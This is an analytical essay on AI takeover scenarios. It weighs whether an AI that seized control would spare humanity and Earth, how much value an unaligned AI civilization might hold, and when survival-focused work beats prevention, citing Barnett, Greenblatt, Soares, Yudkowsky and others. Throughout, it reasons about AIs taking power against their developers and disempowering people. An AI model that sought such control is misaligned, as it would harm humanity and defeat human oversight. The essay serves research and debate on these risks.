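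When pressed for a number, he guessed that unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the value that people lose by failing to align it, though he thought further reflection could move the figure to 0% or above 90%. He still strongly preferred aligned AI because it would give people longer to think before making irreversible decisions.

### Barnett's "catastrophe of replacement"

Matthew Barnett, who favors faster AI development, quotes the PepsiCo passage but is more optimistic about unaligned AI. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he argues that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer a cosmos run by humans, or by AIs that share human preferences, to one run by AIs that don't. Utilitarians care whether beings are happy or get what they want, and both could be true of unaligned AIs.

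His first argument is that AIs might be conscious. Many people think both humans and octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved at least twice, it may not be rare. Leading theories, such as global workspace theory, also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer might copy. A conscious AI could enjoy making paperclips much as a person enjoys owning a luxury watch, and that enjoyment would have value even if the paperclips had none.

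Barnett's second argument is that humans are not very utilitarian. Few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. Most want wealth and comfort for themselves and their families, and many would rather preserve wild places than replace them with data centers full of conscious minds. Developers train AIs largely on human writing, so even an unaligned AI would probably pick up human ideas about what is valuable, and some AIs might be more utilitarian than people are.

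*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (Barnett, 2026) disputes applying Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the galaxies empty for good, but an AI that did so could go on to build a civilization and settle them. Barnett calls this second case a "catastrophe of replacement", a disaster for the eight billion people alive but not an astronomical loss. If humanity keeps Earth, that disaster doesn't happen, or happens only in part, so his argument applies with more force.

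Barnett considers the objection that AIs won't be conscious, which Bostrom expressed with the image of a Disneyland without children. Barnett thinks this objection assumes without justification that biology has a special quality computers can't reproduce. He adds that anyone who wants to delay AI on these grounds must also show that a delay would permanently improve the far future. That is a fair requirement for a policy of delay, but it doesn't affect how good an AI-run cosmos would be.

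A commenter on the 2026 essay objected that the loss is small only if AIs and humans would produce almost exactly the same value. On a linear view, a difference of 1% of the best achievable value equals the value of 10²⁰ ideal solar systems. Barnett can reply that nobody knows whether AIs or humans would produce more value. But the expected difference is small only if the two possibilities balance almost perfectly, and ignorance alone doesn't make that likely.

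### Whether anyone is trying to create value

In the comments on Barnett's 2024 essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that it missed the most important considerations. He expects most of the value in the far future to come from beings who deliberately try to create good lives, and very little from enjoyment that is a byproduct of ordinary economic activity. Suppose that deliberate effort produces a billion times as much value from the same resources. A civilization that spends 0.01% of its resources this way would get 100,000 times as much value from that 0.01% as from everything else.

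Greenblatt thinks selfishness would reduce the value of human and AI futures about equally, so the comparison between them depends on the altruistic minority. He expects thoughtful humans to converge on values fairly close to his own after long reflection. AIs that seized control would probably have strange, specific values left over from their training, and might not care about good lives at all.

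Barnett replied that an AI that gives itself an intensely happy experience for selfish reasons adds as much value as one that creates the same experience for somebody else. Greenblatt agreed that motives don't change what an experience is worth, but he doubted that selfish beings would create many new minds. He argued that about ten billion humans pursuing their own pleasure would use the galaxies very inefficiently. He also thought that current training methods would produce AIs that care about outcomes in the world rather than about their own experiences.

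Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, supported Greenblatt with a toy model. In it, there are a million possible sets of values, one of which is utilitarianism. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, gives each equal weight, and is known to include some utilitarians. An AI aligned with humanity therefore gives utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds a random selection from the million, so on average it gives utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000,000. In this model, human control is a thousand times better for utilitarians than control by an unaligned AI.

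The thousandfold gap comes entirely from assuming that the AI's values are random. If the AI also held 1,000 sets of values but took half of them from the human list, the expected weight would be about 1/2,000, and human control would be only twice as good. Barnett argues that training on human writing makes AI values less random, so the model doesn't refute him. But it shows why people who already hold a set of values should expect to do better by keeping them in place than by drawing a new set.

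Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make people fear their own descendants. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago, so human values can evidently change a great deal over generations. Shah accepted that a future generation devoted to war and slavery would be bad, but expected to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs, because humans share so much background.

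Barnett and Greenblatt may disagree less than their arguments suggest. Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, asked for the best statement of the case that AI threatens humanity, and both gave figures in the discussion that followed. Greenblatt thought unaligned AIs that took over might capture 10–30% of the achievable value. Barnett gave 15% to unaligned AIs built the next day, taking aligned AIs built the next day as 100%. He gave aligned AIs built a century later only 50%, because he cares a lot about people alive now, who would be dead by then. His 15% reflects both the deaths of present people and the value of the galaxies, so it isn't an estimate on the total view.

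If Greenblatt's range is right, then on a linear view a confined future would be worth at least 10²¹ times as much as the solar system alone, but at least 70% less than what humanity could have had. That loss would still be astronomical on this view, even though most of the remaining value would come from the AIs.

### How well humans would have done

Even if AIs would realize little of the cosmos's potential value, the same might be true of humans. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of an ideal one, and that a world guided by no moral theory would have less than 10% of that, or under 1% of the ideal. The blogger expects the second kind of world if humans stay in charge, because people seldom ask what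 would do the most good and often ignore the answer when they know it.

On those guesses, an unaligned AI that achieved 10% of the best possible value would do more than ten times as well as humanity probably would have. But Bentham's Bulldog recommends giving control only to AIs that people have tested thoroughly and found to be aligned and eager to correct their moral mistakes, which excludes an AI that takes power against its developers' wishes.

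Davidson raises the same problem in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*. Current AI models are often nicer, more patient and more honest than people, and developers can train against cruelty and selfishness, which evolution often rewarded. These are reasons to fear a human dictator more than an average AI. But an AI's takeover would reveal something bad about its character, so the good behavior of today's models is weak evidence about how it would use the galaxies. The evidence is weaker still because more capable AIs will probably get more training in economically useful work and proportionally less in being kind and honest.

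### Soares's ranking

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic about unaligned AI. In a 2022 essay that Rob Bensinger helped to write, he ranked four possible rulers of the reachable universe, from best to worst:

1. humans with the help of aligned superintelligence
2. humans who never build superintelligence
3. a random alien species that has solved its own alignment problem
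4. a misaligned AI built by humans

He tentatively thinks that a great deal of value is lost at each step. Assuming that no aliens or alien AIs overwhelm the second group, his odds imply about an 80% chance that its future is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid human civilizations. He would still call the lack of superintelligence a huge tragedy, because superintelligence could make the future orders of magnitude better.

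Soares would rather see the rest of the cosmos go to aliens than to misaligned AI because aliens, like humans, would have evolved. Social life may have given them something like friendship or concern for their young, whereas developers train AIs on whatever tasks seem likely to make them smart. He also thinks that human consciousness depends on accidents of evolution that training would rarely repeat. He was about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs would be conscious. He expected misaligned AI to fill space with something like microscopic squiggles.

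This is almost the opposite of Barnett's view, and neither view has strong evidence behind it. The octopus example suggests that evolution can produce consciousness more than once, but it is weak evidence about minds that didn't evolve. Barnett thinks training AIs to cope with complex physical environments could create similar pressures. Soares says he has only fragments of a theory of consciousness and describes his numbers as rough and unstable.

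Soares's ranking also depends on more than happiness. He thinks people might decide that a civilization of fascinating aliens without any feelings is much better than empty space. On the total view, such a civilization would have no value.

### Space that aliens would settle anyway

If aliens are common, humanity would not have gotten all 20 billion galaxies anyway. Soares guesses that the nearest advanced aliens are more than 100 million light years away, and that humanity's choices determine the fate of a region about 250 million light years in radius. At average density, that region would hold around 70,000 galaxies. An ideal solar system would then score about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 10⁻²², if nobody made good use of the rest of the region.

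Aliens could also settle space that humanity left empty. Riché (2025), in *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, estimates that if nobody from Earth settled space, other civilizations would eventually use 84% of what humanity would have used. This is based on Tristan Cook's (2022) model of how common spacefaring civilizations are. A more conservative estimate, 64%, comes from Lukas Finnveden's (2019) model, in which humanity gets about 5% of the universe within its reach. If humanity stayed home in that model, aliens would settle 64% of its share, leaving 1.8% of the reachable universe unused.

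These percentages depend on which decision theory is used. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the choice reveals about the choices of others. In a large enough universe, exact copies of Earth's people may face the same decisions and make the same choices. Universes with more civilizations contain more copies, so a person who counts the copies' choices has more at stake in those universes, and Riché gives them more weight. The effect is limited because exact copies must also see a sky without aliens, which is rarer where aliens are common.

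For someone who accepts causal decision theory and ignores the copies, the most is at stake in universes where humanity is alone and would get everything. Riché finds that, on this view, most of humanity's potential resources would go unused without humanity. The 84% is therefore an average over possible universes, weighted by how much a decision matters in each, rather than a forecast that anyone could check by observation. It falls sharply if the weights change. Riché argues that someone unsure between the two theories should still mostly follow evidential decision theory because far more is at stake under it, but the same kind of reasoning leads to fanaticism.

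Some resources may decay before aliens arrive, which would lower the estimate. If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth during the one or two billion years that it stays habitable, which would raise the estimate. The estimate also measures resources, not value. Elsewhere in the same series, Riché supposes that aliens would produce 90% as much value as humanity from the same resources, which lowers the share of value recovered to about 75%. The main argument for such a high figure is that nobody knows enough to predict a large difference, and Soares would certainly dispute it.

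If humanity is confined to Earth, the value of the future depends greatly on whether an AI leaves the rest of space alone or settles it. The table uses the 84% estimate and assigns a value of 1 to the best that humanity could have done with its share of space.

| What happens to humanity's share of space | If aliens use space ideally | If aliens get 1% of the possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody from Earth settles it | 0.84 | 0.0084 |
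| An AI fills it with worthless things | 0 | 0 |
| An AI gets 10% of the possible value | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If aliens would use space well, a worthless AI civilization is much worse than extinction without successors, because it keeps the aliens out. Even an AI that achieved 10% of the possible value would do harm by expanding. If aliens would use space badly, that same AI's expansion would be an improvement. In either case, the best future in which humanity is confined is one where whoever would use the galaxies best gets them, and what happens in the solar system barely affects the total value.

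### Suffering elsewhere

An AI might cause suffering even if that was not its goal. Pain seems to have evolved because it is a simple way of guiding behavior, and an AI that built huge numbers of worker minds might use something similar if it took few resources. A commenter on Barnett's 2024 essay doubted that intelligent minds would need anything as crude as pain, but thought fear and stress might still be useful to them. The commenter also expected AIs to spend far more time producing things than enjoying them, so the quality of their working lives could matter more than the pleasures Barnett emphasizes.

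Suffering could be small by cosmic standards and still outweigh everything on Earth. By Bostrom's figures, an AI would need only a hundred-trillionth of one star's power to run as many miserable minds as there are people in common-sense utopia. Soares gives almost no weight to the worst futures, in which the universe is about as bad as physics allows, because he thinks an AI would have to aim for them. But a future much less bad than these can still be far worse than extinction.

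### What the moral views make of it

On the total view, happiness elsewhere can make up for suffering, so the value of a civilization depends on the balance between the two. On critical-level views, which also add up value across people, a new life makes the world better only if its wellbeing exceeds a certain threshold. Bentham's Bulldog points out that a cosmos that is ideal on the total view could therefore be bad on a critical-level view if it contained huge numbers of lives that were only slightly good.

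A person-affecting view that counts only people now alive may be indifferent between all three cases in the opening table. A miserable civilization a billion light years away does them no harm unless they know and care about it. Other versions also count the bad lives of people who don't yet exist, but not the good ones. Suppose an AI runs 10⁴⁵ minds and only one in a trillion is miserable. On these versions, the happiness of the others doesn't offset any of the misery in those 10³³ lives. Such a civilization could therefore be far worse than empty space, even if a total utilitarian would consider it magnificent.

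On satiable views, value has a ceiling, and a future far short of the best possible one can come close to it. Suppose the ceiling is 1, one star's worth of flourishing reaches half of it, and it applies to everything Earth-originating beings do. An AI civilization with 1% of the best possible value and no suffering would then score almost 1, whether or not any humans survived. But if badness has no limit and each star's worth of suffering subtracts 1, half a star's worth of suffering would cancel the value of an ideal solar system.

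Barnett also discusses people who want the human species to continue for its own sake. For them, a future confined to Earth achieves something important even if the rest of the cosmos goes badly, though they may care about that too. Barnett rejects this preference as speciesist when their reasons for it have nothing to do with the welfare of individuals.

All of these comparisons assume that no AI settles the galaxies after human extinction. If an AI would settle them in the same way whether or not it spared humanity, the rest of the cosmos is equally good or bad in both outcomes. Even someone who thinks the AI's expansion is a moral catastrophe can then prefer that people live, because the outcomes differ only in what happens on Earth.

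## Whether an AI in control would leave Earth to humans, and on what terms

An AI that controlled the galaxies could keep people alive using a tiny fraction of its resources. It might not do so, however, and if it did, it's unclear where the survivors would live, because the ways of keeping them alive that use the fewest resources would ruin the planet around them.

### What sparing Earth would cost

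Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, September 2025) estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, copies of their minds that run on computers, might take about a trillionth.

Nearly all of what an AI would lose by sparing humanity comes from delay. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans and then take Earth apart for materials. To keep people alive, it would have to slow down for a while, build shelters first, or do more of its early construction in space. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

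A late start puts more galaxies out of reach because space keeps expanding. Most of the galaxies visible in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure picture of the distant universe, are already beyond reach, judging by the distances in the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). At Ord's rate, each year of delay loses one part in 5 billion of the galaxies still within reach. This share is nearly the same for ships at any speed from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

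| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Equivalent in stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 60,000 |
| 2 days | 10⁻¹² | 10 billion |
| 1 month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 170 billion |
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 trillion |
| 5 years | 10⁻⁹ | 10 trillion |

Greenblatt's billionth therefore allows for about five years of delay, and his trillionth for about two days. The sunlight an AI would give up is negligible by comparison. An AI willing to wait one second for humanity's sake would lose no more by giving humanity the whole solar system forever.

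Christiano reached similar figures in a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, and that sparing them would delay it by closer to a month than a year. If AI developed as abruptly as Soares and his colleagues expect, Christiano thought the delay might be only hours or days. All of these figures rest on guesses about how fast an AI could build industry, but they would have to be wrong by a huge factor for sparing Earth to be a large loss to the AI.

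### The billionaire's $77

An AI that could easily spare Earth would still not do so unless it wanted to. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is about $77. Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to send anyone $77.

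Yudkowsky uses the comparison to answer one specific claim, that AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The comparison works for this purpose because an AI that doesn't care about Earth does slightly better by taking Earth's sunlight than by leaving it.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could keep their sunlight by trading with an AI. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this assumes that both countries go on existing. When cars arrived, many horses' work was no longer worth the hay they ate, and their owners sent them to glue factories. People would have to use Earth's sunlight to produce more value for the AI than the AI could produce with it, and he sees no reason to expect that.

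LessWrong readers pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, over a million times $77. Another noted that he couldn't afford to give $77 to everyone alive, whereas an AI would need to spare only one Earth. A third thought that asking to keep something is more sympathetic than asking for a gift. By contrast, one reader imagined a superintelligence with countless earlier AIs to look after, each with as good a claim to a planet as humans have.

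These replies give some reason to hope that an AI would be generous, but Yudkowsky's narrow point still holds, because Arnault gives to causes he cares about. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 billion watts, or four millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

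### Complete indifference and slight concern

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people at all would kill them without being hostile. As he put it on the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2025, "we tend to die as a side effect." In his account, the AI would use the Sun's energy for its own projects, leaving Earth to freeze, and would also have a use for the energy stored in living things.

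The energy in living things would give an AI little reason to destroy them. Soares recalls, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square meter of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Even if that held for Earth's whole surface, the Sun emits as much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. Speed would be a stronger reason, because protecting Earth's climate would slow the AI down.

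Soares also suggests that an AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman replied in the comments that guarding them would take few resources, because several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with what human bodies need.

Christiano accepts that a completely indifferent AI would probably kill everyone, but he doubts that an AI would be that indifferent. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and humanity would spend far more on preserving nature, helping aliens or respecting gods that most people don't believe in. He estimates that people would give well over a millionth of their resources to respect the wishes of any weaker beings they met. When he wrote, humans were the only minds this capable that anyone had observed, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs would be a million times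 less kind.

He gives two further reasons. First, the messier an AI's values are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them favor weaker beings, and so small a concern makes too little difference for training to remove it. Second, developers train AIs to imitate people and to treat them well, whereas humans evolved to be somewhat kind without anyone aiming for that.

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky thinks humans are kind because of accidents in their history, such as needing to trade favors and tending to live among allies, and that AI training won't repeat those accidents. Christiano answers that if so many accidents all encouraged kindness, that suggests kindness isn't very rare. This seems right, but a single species that turned out kind is weak evidence about minds that people produce in a completely different way. Christiano also grants that an AI would eventually lose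 its kindness if it were trained long enough in situations where kindness was a serious handicap.

Farm animals are an obvious counterexample. People spend a little on protecting animals and a great deal on eating them, so they can care slightly about animals and still treat them terribly. Vladimir Nesov, who thinks permanent disempowerment is humanity's most likely fate under AI, replies that farm animals suffer because they are useful. A mature superintelligence would have no use for humans, so it would gain nothing by treating them badly. That makes exploitation less of a worry, but it also means that only the AI's concern for humans, or a deal with someone else, would keep them alive.

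### A share of the cosmos or a fixed amount

The argument that an AI would give up little by sparing humans also depends on what kind of concern it has for them. A reader of Greenblatt's essay imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it uses as a gain of 1,000, and thought it would slow its expansion to keep everyone alive. But this AI would accept only about two minutes of delay, because in that time it would lose 8 million stars, which it values as much as eight billion lives. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person at about 20 stars.

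Greenblatt considers an AI whose concern for humans scales with its resources. It might set aside a billionth of whatever it had, much as some people give 1% of their income to charity however rich they become. He thinks this is fairly natural, since even people with utilitarian leanings mostly wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. But if an AI cares about humans by a fixed amount, a larger cosmos makes things worse for them, because the AI gives up more for each day it spends on humanity.

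An AI might also be impatient, valuing its projects much less if they come a month later. The delay would then matter to it far more than the lost galaxies would. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI also has less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept a deal.

### What competition does to small concerns

Delaying for a few days to protect people would hardly change the total resources that AIs could collect. But if several AIs are racing for the same resources, one that delays may lose most of its share to one that doesn't. In 2023 Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, more likely than a single AI that didn't care about people.

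Over time, AIs that grab resources faster and copy themselves more would come to outnumber the rest, and a trillionth of concern for humans could disappear after enough copying. Competition among humans has not put the most ruthless people on top. The heads of the largest companies, for example, are mostly less ruthless than drug dealers. But laws and police are much of the reason, and AIs would need something similar.

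Superintelligent AIs might well avoid a race that wastes resources, because it would leave all of them worse off. If there were a race, a patient AI could act ruthlessly while it lasted and be kind afterwards. That would work well for most purposes, but people couldn't live through a period in which Earth was uninhabitable. The AI would have to shelter them until it was habitable again, or keep records from which it could bring them back.

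### Estimates of survival

Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, which could come from its own values or from trade. For example, aliens it met later might offer something in exchange for living humans, or it might spare people because it expected distant civilizations to treat beings like itself better if it did. After allowing for impatience, races and neglect, he estimates about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough to keep people alive.

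His full estimate assumes a takeover has happened. Its three parts overlap because one cause can kill people whom another would have killed anyway.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | about 30% of people die in expectation, including extinction |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance that many or all die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | about 25% of people die in expectation |
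| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people die in expectation |

A reader who accepted Greenblatt's reasoning gave at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call human extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival. They compare the book's title to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison, which is right to shout even though the friend might conceivably survive.

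Nesov gives about 20% to extinction, 2% to a future in which humanity gets a large share of the cosmos, and 1% to something worse, such as an AI that warps people against their wishes. That leaves roughly 77% for permanent disempowerment.

These are judgments, and nobody has measured anything that would settle them. Greenblatt calls his essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill over 99% of people, then lowered it to about a third after thinking a bit more.

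Greenblatt and Nesov are also estimating different things. Greenblatt assumes a takeover, while Nesov considers where AI development is heading if it continues as it is. Greenblatt counts an upload as a death unless the person agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. Nesov counts humanity as surviving even if an AI let everyone now alive die and later recreated the species from genetic data and internet archives, so his 20% for extinction doesn't indicate how many living people would be killed. Neither author estimates how likely people are to keep an intact Earth.

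### Four ways to survive

The word "survival" covers at least four quite different outcomes.

| Outcome | Cost to the AI | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An intact Earth whose people govern themselves | under a billionth | people, nature, cities and institutions |
| A shelter on a ruined planet | probably a few hundredths of a billionth | living people and whatever they carry in |
| Uploads | about a trillionth | minds, if a copy counts as the same person |
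| Stored brain records | about a trillionth or less | information from which someone might restore a mind |

The estimate for the shelter assumes a month's delay. Greenblatt expects uploading people and keeping them physically alive to differ less than they seem to, because either way the AI has to stop and gather people before its industry kills them.

Humanity keeps Earth only if the planet is left intact. People in a shelter may still be on Earth, but they have lost nearly everything that makes it their home. Someone who wants to conserve Earth for its own sake would consider this close to a total loss, even if nobody died. But a shelter preserves living people and the chance of later generations, so on a strict person-affecting view the outcome could still be very good if life inside was good.

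Uploaded people would keep even less of Earth, though with enough computing power they could have far richer lives than people in a shelter. Whether they count as survivors depends on disputed questions about consciousness and identity. An AI could also undermine their consent by making Earth unlivable and then offering a choice between death, a cramped shelter and a luxurious simulation. Most people might choose the simulation, but they would hardly have given up their bodies freely.

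A stored brain record is not a life until somebody runs it, so if nobody ever does, the outcome is no better for the people recorded than extinction. Soares thinks an AI might plausibly store people's brain states to sell to aliens, but he doesn't regard this as much of an exception to the claim that everyone would die.

If the main reason to expect humans to survive is that sparing them would take few resources, the same reasoning favors outcomes that take even fewer. An AI that wanted only to keep its options open would store records and clear the planet. Greenblatt answers that an AI with any real regard for people's wishes would know that most of them want to stay alive in their own bodies, and would spend the few extra resources this takes. That seems plausible for an AI that spares people out of kindness, but much less plausible for one that keeps them as goods to trade.

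### A good life within limits, or a zoo

Nesov thinks life could be excellent for a humanity that an AI decided to spare. A superintelligence could easily provide goods and services, since only matter, energy and time would be scarce. Once it had set aside some resources for humanity, it would have no reason to use them badly. It could meet everyone's needs with a fraction of those resources, and could even leave some problems unsolved so that people still had worthwhile challenges.

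Soares expects that an AI would, at best, keep humans like zoo animals. He and Yudkowsky argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's supplement, that a slight concern for people could take many forms, most of them bad. An AI might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the moral values of the 2020s forever, or steer their development toward something it happened to like. If it gave them a simulated world and left them alone, the first person to master the controls could become dictator until the stars died out.

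Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI's other preferences to distort any concern it has for humanity. People who want to conserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI that wanted to conserve humanity might likewise change people. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations, not forecasts, and they think an AI probably wouldn't keep people at all.

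Christiano finds this a strange account of kindness, because someone trying to help a weaker species would naturally try something else if its members plainly hated the help. Soares replies that people might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, much as teenagers with great power might permanently commit themselves to a foolish philosophy.

Christiano seems right about the early years, because an AI that cared even slightly about people's wishes would notice if they objected to being killed, caged or rewritten. Soares's argument gets stronger with time. Over thousands of years, an AI could shape what people learned and wanted until they no longer objected to anything it did, and it might do this without intending to.

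Nesov's argument shows that an AI could spare the resources to give people a good life, but not that people would get to decide what a good life is, or that they would live it on Earth. He suggests that digitizing everyone might take the fewest resources, and that an AI might make humanity harmless by giving it no direct access to the physical world. People could live very well under these terms while the AI controlled the conditions they lived in.

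Even a generous AI would probably impose some limits. To stop people from building a rival AI, it would have to watch some kinds of research closely, which may require watching everyone. So an intact Earth could be like a self-governing province, with some matters permanently outside its people's authority.

### Whether losing control is bad in itself

Suppose two Earths have the same laws, and their people have the same jobs, friendships and pleasures. On one Earth the people chose the laws, and on the other an AI did. On accounts of wellbeing that count only how life feels, people on the two Earths are equally well off. Losing control is bad on these accounts only if it makes people's lives feel worse.

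If wellbeing means people getting what they want, the harm of AI rule depends on how many people want humanity to run its own affairs. Many do now, so the first generation would lose something even if the AI ruled very well. Their grandchildren might not mind. But an AI could bring that about by shaping what children want, and many philosophers doubt that satisfying desires formed this way does people much good.

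Other accounts treat autonomy as part of a good life, whether or not people enjoy or want it. On these accounts, people on the Earth with AI-made laws are worse off, though perhaps not by much. Hardly anyone today has a noticeable influence on history, and most people exercise their autonomy by choosing their work, partners, friends and beliefs. An AI could let them keep making those choices. In the discussion of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, one reader accepted that humans would be pets under such an AI, in the sense that their choices would no longer affect civilization's direction, but thought individuals might still have great freedom. Another replied that people's choices would no longer shape their own lives either.

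The second reader's claim would be true if the AI managed people closely, but it doesn't follow just from an AI being in charge. Losing collective control and losing control of one's own life are separate harms, and for most people the second would be far worse. Suppose autonomy makes up a quarter of the value of a good life. If an AI removed all of it, a future's score on the person-affecting view would fall from 1 to 0.75. If the AI took only collective control, the score might fall by a few hundredths. On the total view, either loss is negligible compared with the loss of the galaxies.

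This sum may understate the value of autonomy, because other goods can depend on it. A friendship seems worth less if an AI arranged it, and so does a discovery if an AI planted it for someone to find. Still, most people would rather live under a kind ruler than die. One reader in the same discussion said it was better to be a happy pet than dead, and pointed out that many people already depend on others for nearly everything without their lives losing value.

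Some political philosophers think a person with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, people would be unfree under any AI in full control, however it behaved.

### A promise nobody can enforce

People would have no way to hold an AI to its terms. Suppose there is the same small chance *p* each year that the AI ends the arrangement. The chance that the arrangement lasts *t* years is then (1 − *p*)^*t*. The table compares 1,400 years, the life expectancy in Bostrom's model of superintelligent medicine, with the billion years for which Earth should stay habitable.

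| Chance of ending each year | Chance of lasting 1,400 years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 25% | practically none |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | practically none |
| 1 in a billion | almost 100% | 37% |

A promise could therefore be good enough for everyone now alive and still be nearly worthless to someone who cares about humanity's distant future.

The risk would probably fall over time, however. An AI would give up the most by sparing people at the beginning, when every month of delay puts more galaxies out of reach. Once its ships had left and its industry had moved into space, it would gain almost nothing by breaking its word. If it had kept people alive until then, it would probably not kill them later for a little more sunlight.

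But a promise that takes almost no resources to keep may also be fragile. If an AI gives humanity only a trillionth of the weight in its values, a tiny change in those values could remove the protection. Nesov's hope that humanity will endure depends on AIs being able to keep their own values and those of all their successors from drifting. The AIs would have strong reasons of their own to learn how, since drift also threatens everything else they care about.

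An AI might also spare humans to protect its reputation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI that killed its creators would look untrustworthy to any other superintelligence it met, and that it could show good faith by sparing them, which would take few resources. Another objected that humans would be too weak to bargain with, so other superintelligences might see nothing wrong with killing them. The argument also holds only while the AI thinks it might meet another superintelligence.

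A group of AIs could enforce the terms on one another if at least some of them wanted humanity to survive, much as rival branches of a government can protect citizens who have little power. That would make a promise to leave Earth to humans safer once people had it. But rival AIs are also the most likely to race, which would make such a promise harder to get.

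## Whether a confined future is worth aiming for as a fallback

A confined future is an obvious fallback for anyone who wants humanity to have the galaxies but fears it won't get them. However, the researchers and money that go into making survival more likely could instead go into preventing AI takeover. Whether the fallback is worth aiming for therefore depends on how much each kind of work achieves, as well as on how good a confined future would be.

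### A break-even model

All the inputs to this model are illustrative. Suppose AI takeover has a 20% chance, and humanity survives a takeover 75% of the time, which is about what Greenblatt estimates. Extinction is worth 0, a future without takeover is worth 1, and a confined future is worth *c*. If *t* is the chance of takeover and *s* the chance of survival given takeover, the expected value of the future is:

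EV = (1 − *t*) + *t* × *s* × *c*

A prevention effort cuts the chance of takeover by 0.1 percentage points, from 20% to 19.9%. A survival effort with the same budget raises the chance of surviving a takeover by 5 points, from 75% to 80%. Their gains are:

- prevention: 0.001 × (1 − 0.75*c*)
- survival: 0.2 × 0.05 × *c* = 0.01*c*

The prevention effort gains a little less than 0.001 because some of the takeovers it prevents would have left people alive anyway. The survival effort does more good when:

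0.01*c* > 0.001 − 0.00075*c*

0.01075*c* > 0.001

*c* > 0.093

So the survival effort does more good if a confined future is worth more than about 9% of a future without takeover. The next table applies this threshold to scores from the main moral views, treating a future without takeover as the best feasible one. The last column shows how many points of survival would do as much good as preventing one point of takeover.

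| View and what humanity keeps | *c* | Clears the 9% bar? | Survival points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, solar system, the rest wasted | 10⁻²² | no | 5 × 10²² |
| Satiable view that counts stars (*k* = 1), Earth's sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | no | 10 billion |
| Person-affecting view, today's lifespans | 0.03 | no | about 160 |
| Person-affecting view, logarithmic returns, Earth's sunlight | 0.18 | yes | 24 |
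| Satiable view that counts stars (*k* = 1), solar system | 0.5 | yes | 6.3 |
| Satiable view that counts people, common-sense utopia | 0.8 | yes | 2.5 |
| Person-affecting view, the AI shares its medicine | 1 | yes | 1.3 |

A confined future would also mostly satisfy people who want to conserve humanity for its own sake, if humanity survives on an intact Earth rather than in a shelter or as stored brain records.

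MacAskill expects a future without takeover to have less than 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If he is right, *c* would be at least ten times higher on the total view, but this makes no practical difference to a value of 10⁻²².

The value *c* is also an average over all the ways survival could go, including bad treatment. Suppose a confined future is worth 0.5 when it goes well and −1 when it goes badly. The survival effort still meets the threshold if the chance of the bad outcome, given survival, is below about 27%.

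If preventing one point of takeover would take the same resources as gaining *m* points of survival, the bar is 1/(*t* × *m* + *s*). In the original example, *m* is 50.

| Change to the example | Bar for *c* |
|---|---|
| No change | 9% |
| Takeover has a 50% chance | 4% |
| Takeover has a 5% chance | 31% |
| Humanity survives only 10% of takeovers | 10% |
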